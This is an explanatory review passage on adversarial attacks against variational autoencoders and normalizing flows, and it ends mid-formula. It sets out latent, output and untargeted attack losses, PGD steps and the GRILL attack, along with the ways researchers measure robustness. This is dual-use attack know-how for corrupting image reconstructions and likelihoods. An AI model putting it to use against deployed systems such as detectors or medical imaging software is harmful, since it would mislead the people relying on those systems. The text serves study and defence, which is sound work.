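# Adversarial attacks on variational autoencoders and normalizing flows, and whether disentanglement protects against them

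## What are variational autoencoders and normalizing flows, and what does an attacker try to change?

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) and normalizing flows are generative models. These neural networks learn the probability distribution behind a collection of data, most often images, and can produce new examples from it. Both are trained to give real data a high likelihood, and both represent each input by a vector of numbers, the latent code z. A VAE compresses an image into a short code, adding randomness and losing detail, whereas a flow converts the image into a code of the same length without losing any information. VAEs date from 2013. Flows became popular in 2015, according to the review *Normalizing Flows* (2019), though the framework is some years older.

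An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that causes a model to make a serious error. The best-known attacks target image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to see. A VAE or a flow usually doesn't predict a label, so an attacker has to disrupt something else. What that is depends on how the model works.

### The variational autoencoder

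Take a colour photograph of a face, 32 by 32 pixels, which a computer stores as 3,072 brightness values. In the design that Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, a first network, the encoder, reads these values and outputs two short vectors, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Each might have ten entries, the number that Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, fixed for all of the more than 12,000 models they trained. Together μ and σ describe a Gaussian distribution over codes, the posterior q(z|x). The model then draws random noise ε from a standard Gaussian and forms the code

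$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon,$$

where the circled dot means entry-by-entry multiplication. If one entry has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.1, and the noise comes out at −0.5, that entry of the code is 1.15. A second network, the decoder, turns z into a distribution over images, and the centre of that distribution is the reconstruction.

Forming z from separate noise makes it a differentiable function of μ and σ. This is necessary for training, which backpropagates the reconstruction error through z to the encoder's weights. An attacker can use the same process to compute gradients with respect to the input pixels.

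Ideally, training would maximise the likelihood of each image, log p(x). That requires an integral over every code that could have produced the image, and with a neural network as decoder nobody can compute it in practice. Kingma and Welling therefore maximise a quantity that never exceeds it, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

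The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, averaged over the noise. The second is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it penalizes posteriors that differ from a fixed prior p(z), normally a standard Gaussian. When the posterior is Gaussian too, the divergence is exactly half the sum over latent dimensions of μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ². The entry in the example above contributes about 2.5, mostly because σ is so small. The divergence is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1 in every dimension, and if that holds for every image, the code carries no information. Training therefore balances the precision of the codes against their divergence from the prior.

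*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) shows that the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood equals the KL divergence between the encoder's posterior and the posterior that the decoder implies. Raising the ELBO therefore improves the generative model and the encoder together. The same text contrasts VAEs with older methods that fit a separate posterior for each data point by optimisation. A VAE uses one encoder for all data points, which is much faster. But sharing one encoder also weakens security, because the posterior for an altered image is whatever that network outputs, and no step at test time checks it against the decoder.

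### The normalizing flow

A flow has a single network f in place of the encoder and decoder. It maps an image x to a code z = f(x), and its layers are all invertible, so running them backwards turns the code into the image again. Training shapes f so that the codes of real data follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood of any input then follows from the change-of-variables formula, which Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) set out in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*. In logarithms it reads

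$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det J_f(x)\right|.$$

The first term measures how probable the code is under the simple distribution. For a Gaussian, it is highest at the origin and falls with the squared distance from it. The second term accounts for how f changes volume. J_f(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a tiny volume around x. The mapping preserves total probability, so where f expands a small region, the density at x is higher than the density at its code.

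We can check this in one dimension. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the flow f halves each value. The point x = 0 then has code 0, where the standard Gaussian has density 0.40. Multiplying by the derivative of f, which is one half, gives 0.20, the correct density of the data at x = 0.

Computing a general determinant is slow for an image with thousands of values, because the time grows with the cube of the dimension. Designers therefore build f from many simple layers whose determinants are quick to compute, then multiply those determinants together. RealNVP and Glow, the two flows that matter most for the literature on attacks, differ mainly in the layers they use.

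A flow gives the exact likelihood of an input, whereas a VAE gives a bound. A flow also adds no noise when encoding, so the input completely determines the code. Papamakarios and colleagues avoid the word "latent" for this reason. Researchers usually report the likelihood a flow assigns to an image as a negative log-likelihood (NLL) in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image. A higher NLL means the image is less probable under the model.

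### What a disentangled code is

Disentanglement is the property that each latent dimension corresponds to one interpretable factor of the data, which the ELBO does not require. In a disentangled model of faces, changing one dimension might turn the head without affecting the lighting, the camera elevation or the person's identity, whereas in an entangled model the same change could also darken the picture. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) uses synthetic 3D faces that vary in horizontal rotation, camera elevation and lighting.

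Locatello and colleagues note that no single formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted. They work from the intuition above, that a change in one factor should change one entry of the code. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) bases its definition on the symmetries of the world and allows a factor to occupy several dimensions if its structure requires them. Experiments on attacks mostly assume one dimension per factor, because the common disentanglement scores measure that.

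When a VAE's prior treats its latent dimensions as independent, the data alone also cannot single out a disentangled model. Suppose a VAE has two latent dimensions, one for head rotation and one for lighting, under a standard Gaussian prior. If we turn the two axes by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the turn before drawing the face, the prior and the probability of every image stay the same, but each dimension now mixes head rotation with lighting. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such alternatives exist for any prior with independent dimensions, so singling out the disentangled model requires assumptions built into the model and the dataset. In their experiments, the random seed and a method's settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

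Chen and colleagues, citing earlier work, list resistance to adversarial attack among the benefits of codes whose dimensions are statistically independent. But a training objective designed to disentangle, such as the beta-VAE's with its heavier KL term, can change a model in several ways and still leave its factors mixed. If such a model is hard to attack, we need further evidence to show that disentanglement is the reason.

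### How an attacker measures and finds a perturbation

The attacked input is x + δ, where x is the original input and δ is the adversarial perturbation. Without a limit on the size of δ, the attack would be trivial because the attacker could replace the whole picture. The two standard measures of size are the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest entry of δ, ignoring sign.

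The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. On the 3,072-value photograph, with brightness running from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 1.7. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 under both norms, so the faint overall shift is the smaller change by L-infinity and the larger by L2. Neither norm is a model of human vision. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used L-infinity in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and left fuller notions of visual similarity to later research.

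Their paper made projected gradient descent (PGD) the reference method for finding δ. The attacker picks a loss L that is high when the attack succeeds, a maximum size ε for δ, and a step size α. For an L-infinity limit, the procedure is as follows.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises L.
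3. Move each value by α in that direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has drifted more than ε from its original back to the limit.
5. Return to step 2 for a set number of rounds and keep the final image.

As a formula, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(x^{t})\right),$$

with Π for the projection. If ε is 8 brightness levels out of 255 and α is 2, a pixel that moves the same way five times would end 10 levels off, and the projection holds it at 8. A single step of size ε, without the repetition, is the older fast gradient sign method.

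Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do significantly better than PGD. Their evidence comes from classifiers, and they acknowledge that rare, much worse perturbations could still exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

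The procedure doesn't depend on a classifier, so an attacker can use it on a VAE or a flow by choosing a different L. A VAE's code is random, so a perturbation that works for one draw of the noise may fail for the next. But the input fixes the code's mean and standard deviation, and an attack can act on those. Some attacks on VAEs also drop the hard limit on the perturbation's size. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019), Willetts, Camuto and colleagues add the L2 norm of the perturbation to the attacker's loss as a penalty, so the optimiser balances the size of the change against its effect.

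### What there is to attack

The most visible target is the reconstruction. Willetts and colleagues distorted a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman until an ordinary VAE reconstructed something that looked substantially like the magazine editor Anna Wintour. An attacker can also target the latent code, by moving the altered image's posterior close to that of another image. This tends to ruin the reconstruction too, because the decoder's only input is the code. Many systems feed the encoder's codes to another program, so the attack does harm even when the decoder is never run.

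The natural target in a flow is the likelihood. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) raised the negative log-likelihood (NLL) that Glow gave an image of a frog from 1.6 to 150 by changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. They also lowered the NLL of an image of pure noise to 4.2, far below that of the attacked frog.

Finally, the attacker's ultimate target may be a system that uses these numbers. Pope and colleagues give the example of medical imaging software that flags abnormal scans by their low likelihood, where an attack could lead to a false diagnosis. Willetts and colleagues note that engineers place VAEs in front of classifiers as a defence, so a weakness in the VAE is also a weakness in the defence.

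Attackers target different outputs in the two models because only the flow is invertible. A VAE's decoder builds a new image from a short, noisy code, so a wrong code produces a wrong image. Running a flow backwards from the code of a perturbed frog image returns the same perturbed image, up to rounding error, so an attacker has no reconstruction to corrupt. The perturbation does change the code, but the damage appears in the likelihood, which depends on where the code lands and how strongly the network stretches space around the input. A VAE also has an approximate likelihood, which an attacker could target in principle, but the literature on VAEs has concentrated on codes and reconstructions.

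Other work uses these models to attack classifiers. *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) searches the code space of a flow for images that fool a classifier and still resemble clean data. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with the VAE inside the image generator Stable Diffusion. In both cases the generative model works as intended, so the results don't measure how robust VAEs or flows are.

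### What the attacker knows

Most published attacks on VAEs and flows are white-box, meaning the attacker has full access to the model. For PGD, this means knowing the network's structure and weights (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023), which are needed to compute the gradient in step 2. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

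The effect of this difference is clearer for classifiers, where researchers have measured it. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% under black-box ones. Hiding the network's details helped, but over a third of the images could still be misclassified. Dolatabadi and colleagues also describe black-box methods that estimate the gradient from repeated queries, which further weakens the protection. For a model with public weights, such as the Stable Diffusion VAE, full knowledge is a realistic assumption because anyone can download the network and differentiate through it.

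## How can an attacker make a VAE reconstruct the wrong thing?

An attacker who can differentiate through a VAE must choose a loss to optimize. Most published attacks are targeted. The attacker picks a second image, x_t, and searches for a small perturbation δ to the original image x that makes the VAE reconstruct x_t when given x + δ. A latent attack does this by matching the latent code of x + δ to that of x_t, while an output attack matches the reconstruction of x + δ to x_t itself. An attacker with no target can push the reconstruction as far from the original as possible.

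*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes how an attacker could benefit from a targeted attack. Two people share a VAE and save bandwidth by sending only latent codes. The attacker puts a picture of a kitten on a web page, and the sender encodes it and sends the code. The receiver's decoder then produces a different picture, such as a request to send money to the attacker's bank account.

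### The latent attack

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, attacked the code by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,q(z|x_t)\right) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The attacker encodes the target once and stores its mean and standard deviation. Each round then encodes x + δ, computes the divergence between the two posteriors, adds the penalty on the size of δ, and adjusts δ to lower the total, while keeping every pixel between black and white. The VAE's weights stay fixed. Since both posteriors are Gaussian with independent dimensions, the divergence has an exact formula. With subscript a for the attacked image and t for the target, it is

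$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left[\frac{(\mu_{a,i}-\mu_{t,i})^2+\sigma_{a,i}^2}{\sigma_{t,i}^2}-1-\log\frac{\sigma_{a,i}^2}{\sigma_{t,i}^2}\right].$$

The difference between the latent distributions of the attacked input and the target is zero when their means and spreads match. The decoder then receives codes from the same distribution as it would for the target, so it produces the same images.

If λ is close to zero, the perturbation can grow until the codes match, but if λ is very large, the image barely changes and the attack fails. Experimenters usually try a wide range of values because they don't know the best one in advance. The attack is fast because the optimisation doesn't use the decoder.

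### The output attack

In the output attack, the attacker tries to raise the target's ELBO when the encoder reads the altered image. As a loss to minimise, this is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x+\delta)}\left[\log p(x_t|z)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,p(z)\right) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The first two terms are the negative ELBO, with the target as the image to reconstruct. Willetts and colleagues print both terms with the opposite signs, although they describe the aim as increasing the ELBO. Minimising their formula as printed would push the reconstruction away from the target.

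When the decoder's output is a Gaussian with a fixed spread, the first term is the squared pixel distance between reconstruction and target, up to scaling and a constant. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) drops the KL term and minimises the L2 distance to the target image directly. Kos and colleagues keep the VAE's own loss but compare the result with the VAE's reconstruction of the target, which is easier to reach than the target itself.

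An output attack has to run the decoder in every round. Kos and colleagues needed 734 seconds to produce 1,000 adversarial digits this way, compared with 236 seconds for their latent attack.

### Attacks without a target

A maximum-damage attack replaces the target with a hard limit on the perturbation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \left\|g(z_{x+\delta})-g(\mu(x))\right\|_2 ,$$

where g is the decoder's mean image and z with subscript x + δ is a code for the altered input. The limit matters because the loss has no natural stopping point. When Kos and colleagues tried to maximise the distance between codes with only a penalty on the perturbation, the distance could keep growing, and the attack normally failed to produce a reasonable example.

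The attack can work through the posterior's mean or its standard deviation. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2021) compares the two by attacking 25 images on each of several VAEs trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The perturbation could affect the mean, the standard deviation or both, and most of the damage came from the mean. The perturbations had a norm of up to 10, which is large for MNIST, where turning a black image entirely white gives a norm of 28.

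An attacker can still target the standard deviation. *VOID* (2026) describes a method for protecting pictures from imitation by latent diffusion models, which generate images in a VAE's code space. The method makes the VAE assign an inflated variance to the protected picture. In one test, an opponent retrained the whole editing pipeline, including the VAE, with a KL penalty to pull the posterior back towards a standard Gaussian, but the edited pictures were still severely blurred.

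An attacker who only wants to change the code can use an approximation that needs less computation. A small perturbation δ moves the encoder's mean μ by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of μ (the encoder Jacobian). In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) therefore choose δ to maximise the squared length of Jδ, with the norm of δ at most 1. The attacker computes J only once per image. They call this an unsupervised attack, and they call a latent attack with a target a supervised attack. Different starting points led to different perturbations, so they made six for each image.

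More recent attacks adapt the loss to the system that uses the autoencoder. Some detectors of AI-generated images rely on how accurately an autoencoder reproduces a picture. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes two attacks on them. One maximises the distance between the codes of the original and altered images. The other maximises the perceptual difference between the altered image and its reconstruction, which is what the detector measures.

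### What the first experiments found

Tabacof and colleagues trained VAEs on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with 20 and 100 latent dimensions. They ran the latent attack on 25 random pairs of original and target images for each of 100 values of λ. Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the reconstructions. With larger ones, the reconstruction approached the target roughly in proportion to the distortion until the latent codes matched, after which more distortion brought it no closer. The VAEs resisted the attack slightly better than ordinary autoencoders without noise, and the MNIST models resisted it much better than the SVHN models.

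Tabacof and colleagues found that the VAE's reconstruction changed nearly linearly as distortion increased, without the sudden flip they had hoped for. When they attacked classifiers, the predicted probability of the wrong class did jump at some point, but the logits, the scores a classifier computes before converting them to probabilities, also changed nearly linearly. The jump came from the conversion. A VAE outputs an image and has no such final step, which helps to explain why attacking it looked so much harder.

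Kos and colleagues attacked VAEs and VAE-GANs (VAEs trained with an added discriminator network to make reconstructions sharper). Besides latent and output attacks, they trained a classifier on the codes and used a standard classifier attack to find an image whose code it mislabels. On MNIST this fooled the classifier almost every time, but many of the altered digits still didn't reconstruct as the target digit. The classifier could confidently label a code far from the training data even when that code decoded to nothing recognisable.

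The latent and output attacks worked about equally well on MNIST. On SVHN, the latent attack produced about 85 convincing zeros out of 100, while the output attack produced about 5. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the output attack gave better results with slightly less distortion. Kos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the latent attack was consistently the best. Tabacof and colleagues had reported that output attacks only blurred the reconstruction, so the success of an output attack seems to depend on the model and the details of the optimisation.

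These attacks made large changes to the images. On MNIST, the latent attack of Kos and colleagues changed pixels by a root-mean-square average of 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than three times the maximum under a limit of 8/255 per pixel. In a sample of 12 altered SVHN images, the model reconstructed 11 as the target digit, zero. But the attack had partly drawn the target into the inputs, since two of the 12 altered images already looked like zeros before reconstruction and two more could pass for either the original digit or a zero. Random noise of comparable size did not significantly change the MNIST reconstructions, so the direction of the perturbation matters as well as its size.

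### Why success is hard to measure

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the predicted label changes. Camuto and colleagues point out that VAE reconstructions have no such clear threshold, because any change to the input changes the output somewhat. Researchers therefore have to choose how wrong a reconstruction must be, and how small the perturbation must be, for the result to count as an attack.

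Kos and colleagues used a classifier for the first decision. They reconstructed the attacked image, encoded the reconstruction and classified the new code. This gives one success rate for any change of class and another for reaching the target class, and the two can differ completely. When the latent attack targeted a random image of an 8, every 1 they tested changed class, but the classifier recognised none of the results as an 8. The method needs labelled data and misses changes within a class, such as from one face to another.

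Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues scored attacks by the area under a distortion-distortion curve, without setting a threshold for success. They plotted the curve for each pair of images by running the attack with 51 values of the penalty constant. The horizontal axis is the distortion of the input, where 1 is the distance from the original to the target. The vertical axis is the remaining distance between reconstruction and target, where 1 is the distance before the attack and 0 is the distance when the model receives the target itself. The area is near 0 if a tiny perturbation reaches the target, because the curve drops at once, and near 1 if nothing works. A straight line from the top left corner to the bottom right gives 0.5.

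They compared a fully connected VAE and a convolutional one with DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds an image in several steps and can use an attention mechanism to work on one patch at a time. The scores below are averages over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, with 20 image pairs from each. Higher scores mean more resistance, and the 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.03.

| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
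|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 0.95 | 0.47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recurrence and attention both make DRAW more resistant, but the table supports a weaker claim about recurrence. Without attention, going from 1 step to 16 raised the score against latent attacks from 0.19 to 0.75, but left the score against output attacks unchanged within the error. A real attacker would choose the output attack, which would fool this version of DRAW about as easily as the simplest VAE. The full model scored 0.47 against output attacks, which is still a real advantage but only half its score against latent attacks. No attack on any model produced a good copy of the target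 without visibly distorting the input.

### Why attack losses do not compare across models

Willetts and colleagues use the final value of the latent attack loss as a measure of resistance. A high value means that the optimiser could not bring the posterior of the altered image close to the target's. But the KL divergence measures the gap between the means relative to the spread of the posteriors, and that spread varies from model to model. If two posteriors have the same standard deviation σ in every dimension, the formula for the divergence reduces to

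$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|\mu_a-\mu_t\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the attacks on two models both stop with the means 1 apart. If σ is 0.1 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, the divergences are 50 and 2 nats (units based on natural logarithms). The first model looks 25 times as resistant, although both attacks missed by the same distance.

The raw distance between the means would be no better for comparing models. If we doubled every mean and standard deviation and had the decoder halve each code before using it, the distance would double, but the KL divergence to the target and every reconstruction would stay the same. The KL divergence is still useful because it measures how easily codes from the two posteriors can be told apart. But neither number measures what the decoder produces from those codes, so we also have to look at the images when comparing models.

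Kuzina and colleagues measured how much an attack changes both the latent code and the images. For the latent code they used Ω, the KL divergence between the posteriors of the clean and attacked images, averaged over its two directions. For the images they used MSSSIM, a similarity score based on human perception that equals 1 for identical images. In an ideal attack, the clean and attacked inputs have a similarity near 1, while their reconstructions have a low similarity.

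On Fashion-MNIST, raising β, the weight on a beta-VAE's KL term, made the encoder look more robust when measured by Ω. But the reconstructions of attacked images were still closer to the target than to the original, and the perturbations were no more visible. Wider posteriors could explain part of the improvement in Ω. A larger β pulls each posterior towards the prior, whose standard deviation is 1, and a larger posterior standard deviation lowers Ω even if the attack moves the mean just as far. The same widening would make a model look less robust when measured by Willetts and colleagues' final attack loss, because a smaller divergence on that measure means a more successful attack.

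Kuzina and colleagues also attacked NVAE, a hierarchical VAE with many layers of latent variables, then among the best VAEs at generating images. They used a public model trained on CelebA, with 15 original faces and 3 targets. They matched only the top layers of the code to the target's, assuming that these hold broad features and the lower layers hold detail. When they matched the top two layers, the attacked faces had a similarity of 0.97 to the originals. The reconstructions of the attacked faces had a similarity of only 0.25 to the originals' reconstructions and 0.65 to the targets', and took on the target's head pose, hairstyle and smile.

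With eight layers, the reconstructions were slightly closer to the original's reconstruction than to the target's (0.46 against 0.42). But Ω rose from 281 to 803, so the attack that moved the code furthest changed the reconstructions less. Part of the rise may come from counting more layers.

The NVAE result is evidence that depth alone does not protect a VAE, though it does not cover the Seatbelt-VAE, a hierarchical model that Willetts and colleagues trained with an extra penalty. A defender might have caught the attacked faces, because a variant of the ELBO designed for anomaly detection gave them higher anomaly scores than real images. Kuzina and colleagues did not test an attack designed to avoid this check.

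Camuto and colleagues avoid the measurement problem in another way. They fix a tolerated distance r between reconstructions and define the robustness margin as the size of the largest perturbation that keeps them within this distance.

### Weak gradients can make a model look robust

An attack can also fail because the optimiser gets stuck. The attacker computes the gradient of the damage with respect to the input by multiplying the derivatives of every layer, from the output back to the pixels. If a layer's weight matrix has a singular value of 0.001, the layer shrinks the part of the gradient along the corresponding direction a thousandfold. Several such layers can leave the optimiser almost no gradient to follow. A layer like this is called ill-conditioned if its largest singular value is much larger than its smallest.

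Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, argue that this effect has made autoencoders look more robust than they are. Their attack, GRILL, maximises

$$D_{\mathrm{out}}\cdot\sum_{k} D_k ,$$

where D_out is the change in the reconstruction and D_k the change in the output of layer k. By the product rule, the gradient has two parts:

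$$\left(\sum_k D_k\right)\nabla D_{\mathrm{out}} + D_{\mathrm{out}}\sum_k\nabla D_k .$$

If the gradient of D_out fades on its way back through the network, the second part can still change the perturbation, because the early layers have short paths to the input. Multiplying by D_out gives that part more weight as the reconstruction gets worse. The attack was weaker without this factor, when it only summed the changes in the layers.

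GRILL was tested with universal perturbations, where a single δ has to work on every image. On NVAE, which has many ill-conditioned layers, GRILL distorted the reconstructions 38% to 57% more than the baseline attacks did under the same limits. On a beta-VAE, whose layers are better conditioned, it only matched the strongest baseline. This pattern fits the paper's explanation, as do histograms showing that the baseline attacks' gradients on NVAE stayed close to zero.

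The explanation is probably incomplete. A small singular value can hide a weakness only in a nonlinear network, where the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the effect of larger perturbations. In a purely linear network, it would shrink the effect of a perturbation as much as it shrinks the gradient. GRILL also beat the strongest baseline by up to 12.7% on a VAE with a total correlation penalty, whose layers were only mildly ill-conditioned. To save computation, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues compared GRILL on NVAE only with latent attacks, so an ordinary output attack might have come closer to GRILL's results. Still, the larger distortions show that NVAE is less robust than it appeared under the baseline attacks.

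GRILL's lead over the baseline attacks widened when the models had a defence that adjusts the code at test time towards more probable values. With full knowledge of the defence, GRILL caused up to 78% more distortion than the strongest baseline on the beta-VAE and up to 102% more on NVAE. The defence reduced the damage from every attack, but it offered less protection than the baseline attacks alone would have suggested.

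## Why does a small change to the input move a VAE's output so far?

The encoder turns a change in the pixels into a change in the latent code, and the decoder turns that into a change in the reconstruction. A small change can grow at either stage, so Willetts and colleagues trace a VAE's vulnerability to how smooth the encoder and decoder are.

For very small perturbations, the chain rule gives the combined effect of the encoder and decoder. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues write the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder as the decoder's Jacobian multiplied by the encoder's. If the encoder stretches a perturbation of norm 0.1 fivefold and the decoder stretches the resulting change in the code fourfold, the reconstruction moves by 2. It moves less if the decoder responds weakly to the latent direction that the encoder stretches most.

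Most directions in pixel space have little effect on a VAE's code. If the image has 3,072 pixel values and the code has ten entries, the encoder Jacobian has only ten rows, so to first order the mean code responds to at most ten independent directions. A random perturbation typically has only about 6% of its length in those directions (the square root of 10/3,072), but an attacker can put the whole perturbation in them. This helps explain why random noise had so little effect on the digits that Kos and colleagues tested, while an optimised perturbation of similar size changed them.

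### A VAE without noise behaves like a lookup table

Willetts and colleagues consider an encoder that adds almost no noise. Each training image would then get practically the same code every time, and training would test the decoder only at those codes. A powerful enough decoder could store one picture per code, like a lookup table, and two neighbouring codes might hold a shoe and a shirt. The reconstruction error would not favour placing similar images close together. A small change to the pixels could therefore move the code a long way, and even a short move could make the decoder output a different picture.

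Such a model also has gaps in its aggregate posterior, the average of the posteriors over the dataset. Suppose the code has one dimension, and the posteriors for two images have means 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Almost every code drawn for them in training lies within 0.03 of 0 or 1. The code 0.5 is 50 standard deviations from both means, so the training loss is the same whatever the decoder produces there. An attacker who moves a code into this gap can get an arbitrary picture.

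If we raise the standard deviation to 0.5, both images often produce codes near 0.5, and the decoder lowers its average error by producing a blend of the two. Blending similar images causes less error than blending different ones, so training now favours giving similar images neighbouring codes. Willetts and colleagues borrow the term "overlap" from earlier work on disentanglement to describe how much the posteriors of different images share the latent space.

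The KL term of the ELBO pulls every posterior towards the prior, so we might expect it to close the gaps. Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, explain why some remain by splitting the ELBO, averaged over the dataset, into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[H(q(z|x))\right].$$

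The first part rewards accurate reconstruction and favours narrow posteriors, because noise in the code blurs the result. The middle part rewards codes that are probable under the prior. The last part is the entropy of the posterior and favours wide posteriors. Training ends in a compromise in which the aggregate posterior doesn't match the prior, and some regions that the prior covers receive few codes or none.

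Gaps can't be the whole explanation, though, because a successful targeted latent attack moves the input's code in among the target's codes, where the decoder has had plenty of training. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) suggest that an attack moves the code to a region with low probability under the true posterior, the distribution over codes that the decoder implies for the input. This would explain targeted attacks too, because the target's codes decode to something quite unlike the attacked image and so have low probability under that posterior. If this hypothesis is right, the decoder could be used to detect the encoder's error.

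Kuzina and colleagues argue that the encoder is at fault, partly on the basis of a lemma about the true posteriors of the clean and attacked images. The lemma shows that the KL divergence between these posteriors shrinks faster than the norm of the perturbation as that norm approaches zero. This is weak evidence against the encoder, because the encoder's own posteriors have the same property whenever the network is smooth. If their standard deviations are equal, the divergence between them is about ‖Jδ‖²/2σ², where δ is the perturbation, J is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean and σ is the shared standard deviation, so it shrinks with the square of the perturbation's norm. Kuzina and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma applies only to vanishingly small perturbations, and attackers use larger ones.

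### How noise smooths the decoder

Camuto and Willetts (2021), in *Variational Autoencoders*, work out how noise in the code acts on the decoder during training. For a Gaussian decoder with a fixed spread, the squared reconstruction error, averaged over the noise, splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(z)-x\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}\,g(z)-x\|^2 + \mathrm{Var}\,g(z).$$

The variance measures how much the reconstruction changes from one draw of the noise to the next. To first order it is

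$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\left\|\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\right\|^2 ,$$

so training penalises a steep decoder, and doubling σ quadruples the penalty on the same slope. Higher derivatives enter with higher powers of σ. Once σ is large, the penalty therefore falls most heavily on decoders whose output changes back and forth rapidly as the code moves.

Camuto and Willetts trained small VAEs to reproduce a wavy curve, with σ fixed at 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The reconstructed curve lost more of its rapid oscillations as σ increased. Reconstructions of CelebA faces also lost detail and became more alike when σ rose from 1 to 2. A smoother decoder makes it harder for an attacker to move the output far, but it also reproduces ordinary images less accurately.

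The theory doesn't guarantee a smooth decoder. Camuto and Willetts relate the variance to the Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope a function has anywhere, but their inequality only sets a minimum for that constant. Lowering the variance therefore allows a smaller constant but doesn't guarantee one. Noise in the code also affects the encoder only indirectly. Camuto and Willetts added noise to the input images during training to smooth the encoder's mean.

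### The robustness margin

Camuto and colleagues turn these ideas into a measure of robustness for a single image. They first choose a distance r that a reconstruction may move. The VAE is r-robust to a perturbation δ if its reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within that distance:

$$P\left(\|g(z_{x+\delta})-g(\mu(x))\|_2\le r\right) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The definition compares reconstructions with g(μ(x)), the picture decoded from the clean image's mean code. It uses a probability because the encoder's noise makes each reconstruction different. The robustness margin R is the radius around x within which the VAE is r-robust to every perturbation. Averaging R over the dataset gives a score for the whole model.

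The distance r must be large enough to allow for the noise, because the VAE has no margin if reconstructions of the unperturbed image fall outside r half the time. To first order, an r above √2 times the root-mean-square spread of those reconstructions is enough. Camuto and colleagues call this condition necessary, but their proof uses Markov's inequality, which shows only that it is sufficient. For example, with a one-dimensional output and Gaussian noise, any r above 0.67 standard deviations is enough.

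Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the margin:

$$R \ge \frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J\|_F},$$

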